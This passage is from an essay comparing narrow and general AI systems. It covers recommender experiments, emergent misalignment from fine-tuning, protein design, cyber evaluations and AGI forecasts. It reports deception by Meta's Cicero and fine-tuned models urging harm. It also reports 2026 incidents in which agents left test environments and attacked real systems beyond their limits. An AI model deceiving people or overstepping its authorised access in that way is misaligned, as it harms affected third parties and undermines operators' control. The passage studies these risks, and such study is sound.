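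Later experiments did not need a platform's permission. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site with YouTube content and varied how one-sided its recommendations were (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users either to keep their current feed, ranked or chronological, or to switch to the other (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

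| Experiment | Participants | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change in polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected; effects above 0.12 standard deviations unlikely |
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 | Short viewing sessions | Limited |
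| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 10 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 5,000 on X | 7 weeks | Ranked feed switched on: priorities about 5 percentage points more Republican; switched off: no comparable effect |

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment helps explain why the earlier results looked reassuring. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching back, so their chronological feeds then contained posts from accounts the ranking had led them to. Guess and colleagues only switched the ranking off, for people who had mostly used it for years, so they could have missed a change that had already happened. Critics also pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ordinary feed around the election, which may have made the comparison group's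 feed less harmful than usual.

None of this confirms Russell's mechanism. On X, opinions moved in one political direction, not towards both extremes, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between the parties. Nobody measured whether users became more predictable. A feed that happened to favour conservative posts could have produced the same result without learning to change people. Piccardi and colleagues showed that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but the researchers chose the order themselves.

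There is better evidence that ranking for engagement promotes content that people don't want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what 806 Twitter users saw in the ranked feed with what they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 per cent in chronological order. The ranking selected posts that users were likely to react to, but users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them.

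A small effect can matter when a system reaches many people. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's feeds for a week. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) found that this changed the emotional tone of the users' own posts by at most 0.02 standard deviations, too little for any one person to notice. They calculated that even a much smaller effect would alter hundreds of thousands of posts a day across Facebook.

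A feed's ranking system can also influence people without broad knowledge of language and psychology. It writes nothing and doesn't have to understand the arguments it spreads. Activists, journalists and ordinary users write the posts, mostly without knowing that they are supplying the persuasion. The system only has to learn which posts get a reaction and show those to more people.

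## Does training on one task keep a system narrow?

The safety case for narrow systems depends on a system trained for one task learning little about anything else. But developers don't choose what a system learns in order to do the task they set. How narrow the system is also depends on where its training starts. A chess network starts with random parameters, while many specialised language products start as a general model that a company trains further on, say, legal documents.

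### A network that learned the Othello board

Othello is a board game in which each move must trap some of the opponent's discs and flip them to the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, with the sole task of predicting the next move. They treated each game as a sentence and each of the 60 playable squares as a word. They did not give the model the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares were neighbours.

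After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, the team trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then used probes to test whether the network represented the board internally. A probe is a small program trained to predict one kind of information from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The researchers ran the network on partial games, recorded its activations and trained probes to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. They tested the probes on examples they had not used for training.

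| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A flexible probe might reconstruct the board itself from traces of the moves. The untrained network serves as a control, because its activations also carry some information about the moves. The two-layer probe still got a quarter of the squares wrong on that network, so training must have put the board into a form that was much easier to read.

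A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. To test whether it did, the team altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The linear probes did badly because they were trained to identify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead encodes them as "mine" or "yours". A disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next, so working out its colour also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts as required. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked even on a network with a single layer.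 Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models learned the layout of the board from the game.

These experiments show that a network can learn more than its task explicitly requires. But the moves completely determine the state of the board, which a short program could calculate. Probes find only what researchers train them to find, so they can't prove that the network had learned nothing else. However, a list of random legal moves contains no information about people or computers, so training on one task probably does keep a network like this narrow.

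The same process could teach a system much more if the data were richer. A model trained to predict the next word in customers' letters would do better if it represented how angry each customer was, so training could produce that representation without anyone specifying it.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Meta's Cicero is narrow in the sense that it only plays Diplomacy, a game of military conquest in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. But to play well, it has to exchange messages with the people it plays against.

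Meta's developers made and publicised significant efforts to train Cicero to be honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) argues that they failed. According to the paper, Cicero made a commitment in one game that it never intended to keep, and in another it attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement with the person playing that country. Cicero also gave one player the false impression that it was a person with a girlfriend, which may have increased the player's trust.

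A broken promise doesn't prove deception, because a player can promise peace sincerely and change plans later. Premeditated deception is a more serious charge, because it means Cicero was already planning something else when it made the promise. Cicero's message about having a girlfriend was false whatever Cicero was planning, but it is harder to tell whether Cicero produced it to win trust.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the human players, but the researchers attribute this to its strategy and found that it struggled to deceive and persuade. This is compatible with the examples in *AI Deception*, because a system can sometimes mislead people without being good at it or needing to do it to win.

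Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so Cicero is not an example of harmful behaviour spreading beyond the task. Cicero only plays Diplomacy, so nobody could test whether it would lie elsewhere. But the ability to mislead people is useful in far more situations than the ability to play chess. Cicero also mentioned having a girlfriend, which has nothing to do with the rules of Diplomacy, so it must have learned something about how people talk about their lives. Like Drexler's translation service, it had a narrow task that required broader knowledge.

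### When narrow training changes a general model

Companies often specialise a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that this can change the model's behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. They called the effect "emergent misalignment", and Nature published their work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

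Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports a rate of 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, a later model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the results were published had not expected anything like this.

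The 20 per cent figure exaggerates how often the model misbehaved. It comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in control experiments where Betley and colleagues used secure code, or insecure code that they presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning nor flawed code was enough by itself. The effect seems to have depended partly on what the examples implied about the motives of whoever was answering.

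Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment for every subject, while fine-tuning it on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

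Wang and colleagues also found an internal pattern, associated with toxic characters in text, that became more active after this kind of training. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar patterns in four open models. They searched a million web documents of the kind used to train such models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

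The breadth of the original model therefore matters a great deal. GPT-4o had been trained on text about criminals, tyrants and hostile robots before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, and the fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to behave like them. A network trained only on Othello moves has not learned about such characters, so these experiments are not evidence that a system trained from scratch on one task would behave maliciously elsewhere.

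The emergent misalignment results are more worrying for specialised products built from general models. Acemoglu suspects that tuning a large model for one field distorts its behaviour in others, and these results are good evidence that this can happen. The same effect is a problem for his own proposal if developers make the single-domain applications he prefers by fine-tuning a general model. Such a product may acquire faults that testing in its own field would not reveal.

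### When the effect stays confined

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code both times.

The researchers also saved copies of the models during training, and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed. In five of the seven training runs that produced this change, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early, while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, stopping early would have kept 75 and 87 per cent.

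Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight types of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r₀ and r₁ are the rates of a behaviour before and after fine-tuning, the score is

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

For example, a model whose rate of deception rose from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5, because the rate rose half of the way to 100 per cent. Control models, trained on the same questions with good answers, scored close to zero. Average scores for the other models ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

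The two extreme scores, from Ministral and Qwen3.8, call for some caution. Ministral lost general ability during fine-tuning, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left part of the model unchanged, so it may have been harder to alter in any way.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The results may differ partly because Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters and used many datasets besides code. After training on insecure code, their models gave essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, which fits the earlier finding about smaller models. Training on bad advice seems to trigger misalignment more strongly than training on bad code.

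The form of the examples matters as well as their content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Such changes of format reduced misalignment by about half on average. The researchers also compared the original model's activations on the training examples with its activations on each of 822 test questions. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers grouped the questions and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, but many other layers showed the same pattern. Questions that seem unrelated to the training data may therefore be closer to it in the model's activations than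 people assume.

Ordinary data can also dilute the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when researchers mixed normal conversations into the training data, only one of six models became significantly misaligned. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to completely reverse the effect of training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about quick recoveries, because a difference in answer length largely explained one recovery in its experiments. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

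Nobody has found a dependable way to fully train a model on bad examples while confining the damage to the subject of those examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that attempts to do this by changing the learning schedule did not improve behaviour elsewhere without reducing performance on the training task. Training on good examples is much less risky, although Schreiber and Goldstein found that even training on secure code made some models behave slightly worse.

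### What an agent with many goals must know

The experiments cover particular systems, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof about any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. It shows that such an agent must contain a predictive model of its environment, however its developers built or trained it.

In their paper, a world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. (Other researchers use the term more loosely, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.) The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can see everything relevant and can eventually get from any situation to any other. The agent must also come reasonably close to the best possible success rate on goals with up to n steps. If P is the true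 probability of some change and P̂ is the estimate that the agent's choices reveal, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here δ is the agent's greatest shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.24 for goals with up to 11 steps, and by at most 0.07 for goals with up to 101 steps. Even if δ is 0.9, the maximum error is still about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals with up to 1,001 steps.

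The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices between two incompatible goals. A similar method would reveal what a gambler knows about a biased coin. She could be asked to bet on whether it will land heads more than 50 times in 100 tosses, then more than 60, 70 and 80. If she switches from betting that it will to betting that it won't at around 70, she must have a good idea that the chance of heads is about 70 per cent, even if she never mentions it.

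This doesn't work for an agent that pursues only immediate results. Suppose one lever opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. An agent whose goal is to open the door on its next move only has to pick the first lever, and it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The agent may still have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. The Othello network isn't an example of the theorem either, since it predicts one move at a time and the probes found a record of the current board, not a forecast of what each action would do.

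The theorem partly supports both sides of the argument about narrow systems. Its proof needs only a small set of simple goals, but an agent that can achieve them must already have enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. A short list of tasks is therefore not enough to keep an agent's knowledge narrow if those tasks require long plans.

But "general" here means able to pursue many goals in one environment. A robot that can do any sequence of jobs in a warehouse needs a model of the warehouse but not of the street outside. That model might also be inaccurate about rare accidents, because the theorem allows large relative errors for unlikely events. Limiting the environment is therefore a more promising way to limit a system's knowledge than limiting its list of tasks.

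The result is about information, and does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. Real environments rarely meet all the theorem's conditions. In the team's test, which had 20 situations and five possible actions, the agents failed completely at some goals. This broke the theorem's main requirement, but the researchers could still extract fairly accurate models from the agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can't see everything, act partly at random or are less general, although random behaviour makes the extracted model less accurate.

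### Leaving data out of training

A more direct way to limit what a system knows is to remove a subject from its training data. King and colleagues excluded viruses that infect people from the training data of a specialised model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried the same approach with general language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They wanted models that anyone could download and modify, but that would stay ignorant of biology that might help someone develop a weapon.

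Their filter searched for suspicious terms, which appeared in about 8 per cent of the documents. The strictest version removed all of these documents. A less strict version passed some of them to a second program, which judged whether each one was really about the dangerous subject. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training used. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter.

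The filtered models did much worse on questions about the excluded subject, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated fields. The models' ignorance also substantially withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the subject. That is more than ten times as much text as safeguards that developers add after training could withstand.

The models were small, though, and the test used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Even the unfiltered model got only about half of them right. A filter that removes every document with certain terms also removes harmless biology, so a model meant to help medical researchers would probably lose useful knowledge. Developers also have to filter before training, so correcting a filtering mistake could mean retraining the model.

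Filtering probably works best for facts that a model can't work out from the remaining data. The Othello network learned to make legal moves in games with an opening it had never seen, because the other games followed the same rules. A detailed laboratory finding is much harder to deduce from other subjects, but a more capable model might fill more of the gaps. The villains that seem to contribute to emergent misalignment would be harder to filter out than such a finding, since they appear throughout fiction, history and the news.

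O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects much less when a model can search the internet than when it works without outside sources. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, but none of the defences they tested held against every attack.

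## Do specialised or general systems become dangerous first?

Even if developers can keep a system narrow, the value of doing so depends on which kind of system becomes dangerous first. If specialised systems stay ahead, a dangerous ability could appear in a program that covers only one field, and people watching for general AI would get no warning. If general models overtake them, the same ability will appear in a system that can also plan, write software and deal with people. So far, which kind is ahead differs from field to field.

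### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of chemical units, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes so accurately that the organisers of the field's main contest considered the problem largely solved for single proteins.

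DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 published protein structures and huge databases of amino acid sequences. The sequences contain evidence of a protein's shape because, if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes as well. The network compares related proteins from many species, finds positions that tend to change together, and infers that they are close to each other. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example of a specialist's advantage, and they credit its success to training and a design aimed only at predicting protein structure.

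In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* challenged that advantage by claiming that the company's general language models can design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. The table shows results from some of the paper's computer tests, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The docking result is for GPT-6.2, and the others are for an unreleased model.

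| Task | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | Proteina: 17.1% |
| Work out how a small molecule docks with a protein | About 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predict a whole structure from its sequence | 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

The last row gives an average TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. A score above about 0.5 usually means the two have the same overall fold. So the general model did well at design but failed at structure prediction, AlphaFold's own task. Scores are improving, though, from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*.

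The difference between the tasks probably comes from the data they need. A designer can choose among many shapes that would work, and a model that writes code can calculate the geometry. But a natural sequence has roughly one correct structure, and the best clues to it are statistical patterns across millions of other sequences, which the specialised models learn in training.

All these figures come from OpenAI, which has not revealed what biological data it trained on, so some of the successes may be memorised answers. Memorisation is less likely in a test by Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, because it used little-known bacterial proteins. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted the proteins' sequences better than specialised protein models did. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI* that Martin Pačesa,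 a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, still expects specialised models to keep an edge on most individual tasks.

### Olympiad mathematics

General models caught up much faster in mathematics. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points on the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold.

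AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It could therefore learn much as AlphaZero did, by attempting huge numbers of problems and training on the proofs that passed. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. The systems solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

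In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, DeepMind's general-purpose model, scored 35 points and reached the gold-medal standard. It read the problems in English and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the students' time limit.

The improvement was smaller than the seven extra points suggest. The problems were different, and the gold threshold had risen from 29 to 35, so both entries finished within a point of the threshold for their year. The more important change was that nobody had to translate anything. Deep Think had some specialised preparation too, since DeepMind gave it a collection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems.

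By 2026, general models were scoring close to full marks on a similar contest. Adaptive Security, a company that sells security training, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6 per cent on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's best model at the time scored 95.2 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, scored 42.3 per cent.

Automatic checking gave specialised systems their early lead, but developers can use it to reward general models for correct answers too. General models also benefit from what they have learned about language and reasoning. Contest problems have short solutions that experts can mark, so contest scores are weaker evidence of how well a system would do research that takes months.

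### Chess and the bitter lesson

Specialised systems still play chess better than general ones. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned company that runs machine-learning contests, held a chess tournament for leading language models. Several of them lost pieces to elementary blunders, and one forfeited its games because it kept proposing illegal moves. Newer language models may play much better, but a chess engine has two advantages that are hard to match. It can examine millions of positions a second, and it can train on as many games against itself as its developers have the computing power to run, with an exact result for each one.

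The design of language models is not the main obstacle. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million chess games in which the engine Stockfish had rated the possible moves. It reached grandmaster strength without searching ahead, with a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. That strength came from training on specialised data rated by a specialised system.

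Chess is also a standard example in an argument that many people take to favour general AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a field into a program, which helps at first and then holds it back. Eventually a simpler method that can use far more computing power overtakes it. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that scale best.

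In his account, the chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won mainly through massive search. (Its rules for scoring positions still came from human experts.) The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract in the 1970s.

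Goldfeder and colleagues accept all this but deny that it counts against specialisation, because knowing about a field is different from concentrating on it. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but they expect the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. AlphaZero fits both views because its learning method contains no chess strategy and its chess network only plays chess.

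They are right that Sutton's lesson is about how developers build a system, not how many things it can do. But a specialist's advantage at equal cost won't decide which system is ahead if the costs are very unequal. By Aguirre's figures, GPT-4 took about 100,000 times as much computation as AlphaFold, so one-thousandth of GPT-4's computation would still be 100 times what AlphaFold used. Companies can sell a general model to every industry, so they can afford to outspend a specialist in its own field even if that field isn't a priority for them. The structure-prediction scores show that this extra spending doesn't guarantee that the general model will do better.

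### Cyber skill without cyber training

In computer security, the AI systems that most worry the British government are general models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests them on isolated exercises and simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at expert-level exercises 73 per cent of the time. A year earlier, no model could complete any of these exercises. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take people 20 hours. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

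AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of the same model had finished that attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. No one was defending either network, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no intentional way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building it took five months and that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

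AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. The table's results come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and its typical times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
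| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the true success rate on this network were under about 78 per cent, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be below 5 per cent. The models' success rate could be different on real networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users.

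Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

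Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its cyber abilities to its skill at coding and reasoning. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Anthropic also reported large gains over its previous best model on many other benchmarks, which fits this explanation. AISI sees the same pattern in other companies' models, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

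Cyber skills and general software skills have also improved at similar rates. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its figure for software tasks in general is 4.2 months, based on data from the research organisation METR. A single underlying skill would explain the similarity, but bigger budgets could also have improved two separate skills at similar rates. Outsiders also can't inspect Anthropic's training data. Even without exercises designed to teach security, a model can learn about it from ordinary writing about programming, which contains a great deal about security flaws.

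Narrow programs have searched for software flaws for many years. Anthropic reports that its language model Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used piece of video software, that automated testing tools had missed despite running the faulty line five million times. This is a single example that Anthropic chose, and the tools remain far cheaper to run. But they mostly try huge numbers of inputs, whereas a language model can also work out what code is meant to do.

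General models have improved so quickly at hacking partly because code is plentiful and a computer can check whether it works. Understanding how a program works also makes it easier to see how it could fail. A developer who trains a model to be excellent at programming will therefore probably give it some hacking ability too, which makes that ability much harder to leave out than knowledge of particular biological viruses.

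### General agents that use specialist tools

A general agent with a computer does not need to be good at chess to win, because it can run Stockfish. General agents can use specialised systems in science too. In OpenAI's laboratory test, GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate shapes for small proteins that might attach to five medically important targets. A specialised model then proposed amino acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

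OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 of these proteins, and 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised system, reported higher success rates. It adds that the rate depends on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing and on what they count as attachment.

In another experiment, GPT-6.2 itself wrote the sequences for small proteins whose shapes it had been given. Its success ranged from 75 of 88 attempts for one target to 8 of 59 for another. Attachment is only an early step towards a medicine, since a protein can attach to its target without affecting it. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says key stages still need specialised systems.

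The ability in the first experiment is hard to classify as narrow or general. The general model could not have completed the process without the specialised models, which could not have decided what to do with one another's results. A safety test of GPT-6.2 without its tools would underestimate what it can do, and testing each tool by itself would not show how much easier the tool is to use through a general model. OpenAI points out that coordinating specialised biology models takes considerable expertise, whereas a general model accepts instructions in plain language.

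Which kind of system becomes dangerous first depends partly on who is using it. Suppose a specialised tool acquires a dangerous ability in year *s*, general agents learn to operate the tool in year *o*, and general models can match the ability without the tool in year *r*. An expert can use the ability from *s* or *r*, whichever is earlier. Someone who can't operate the tool has to wait until the later of *s* and *o*, when both the tool and an agent that can operate it exist, unless *r* comes first.

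If, for example, the dates were 2027, 2029 and 2033, the expert would have the ability in 2027 and the other person in 2029, four years before any general model had it alone. Operating a tool is usually easier than replacing it, so this order seems plausible in many fields. In biology, though, the other person would still have to do the laboratory work that most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed at.

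### The unauthorised actions of 2026

Tool use also lets general agents affect the world in ways their operators did not intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation and those behind the breaches Anthropic disclosed ran on general models. So did an agent that acted against real software developers in an AISI test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that agents have left their test environments and attacked real systems, including those of Australia's health ministry and US government bodies.

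In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the main explanation was that the agents continued their tasks despite the harm. In the AISI test, the agent reasoned that the website it had reached was probably real, but apparently still decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

None of these explanations involves a person who wanted to harm the real targets, so the incidents bear more on loss of control than on misuse. Defences against misuse, such as checking users' identities and refusing malicious requests, would have done little here because the users were the companies' own staff and official testers. Better isolation and monitoring would have been more relevant. The incidents were not a full loss of control, since people found out what the agents had done and could still stop them. In some cases the testers had also asked for attacks, though not on those targets.

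Breadth seems to have contributed. The agents had to write software, interpret their instructions and judge whether they were being tested, and a network that only predicts protein structures can do none of this. But the leading agents of 2026 are all general, so nobody has seen how an equally skilled agent that knew only about computer networks would behave. With a goal and an internet connection, it might overstep its limits in much the same way, and it would know even less about the people affected.

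## How forecasts and laws use generality

Forecasters and lawmakers have to decide what to look for before they know which kind of system will become dangerous first, and many look for generality. Forecasters ask when AGI will arrive, and several laws apply their rules for powerful models only to general ones. Looking for generality works well enough when dangerous abilities appear in general systems, as they have in computer security, but it works badly when one appears in a system too narrow to count as general.

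### What Metaculus counts as general AI

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, hosts two well-known questions about the arrival of general AI. The easier one is about "weakly general AI", which an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, simply called AGI. A single system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to distinguish it from a person in conversation, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
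- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd questions, which test common sense by asking what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

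The system must also be unified enough to explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress in the game. This excludes four specialised programs joined together, however well they perform.

*When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, the prediction market Manifold's copy of the harder question, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and can send pictures and sound. The system must also control a robot to assemble a complicated model car, average 90 per cent on exam questions from many subjects with no subject below 75 per cent, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

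The table compares the median dates on Metaculus in June 2026 with those on Metaculus in October.

| Question | June median | October median | Middle half of the October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | June 2028 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI system | February 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Both dates moved much earlier in four months, but the forecasts have shifted by large amounts before. The Decoder reported that the forecast for the weaker question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed, and the question was still open that October.

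Some of the forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligent AI to follow weakly general AI by about 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that would be early 2030, about ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But the mismatch may also mean that some people forecast their own idea of AGI instead of the listed criteria.

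### How one missing skill can delay the answer

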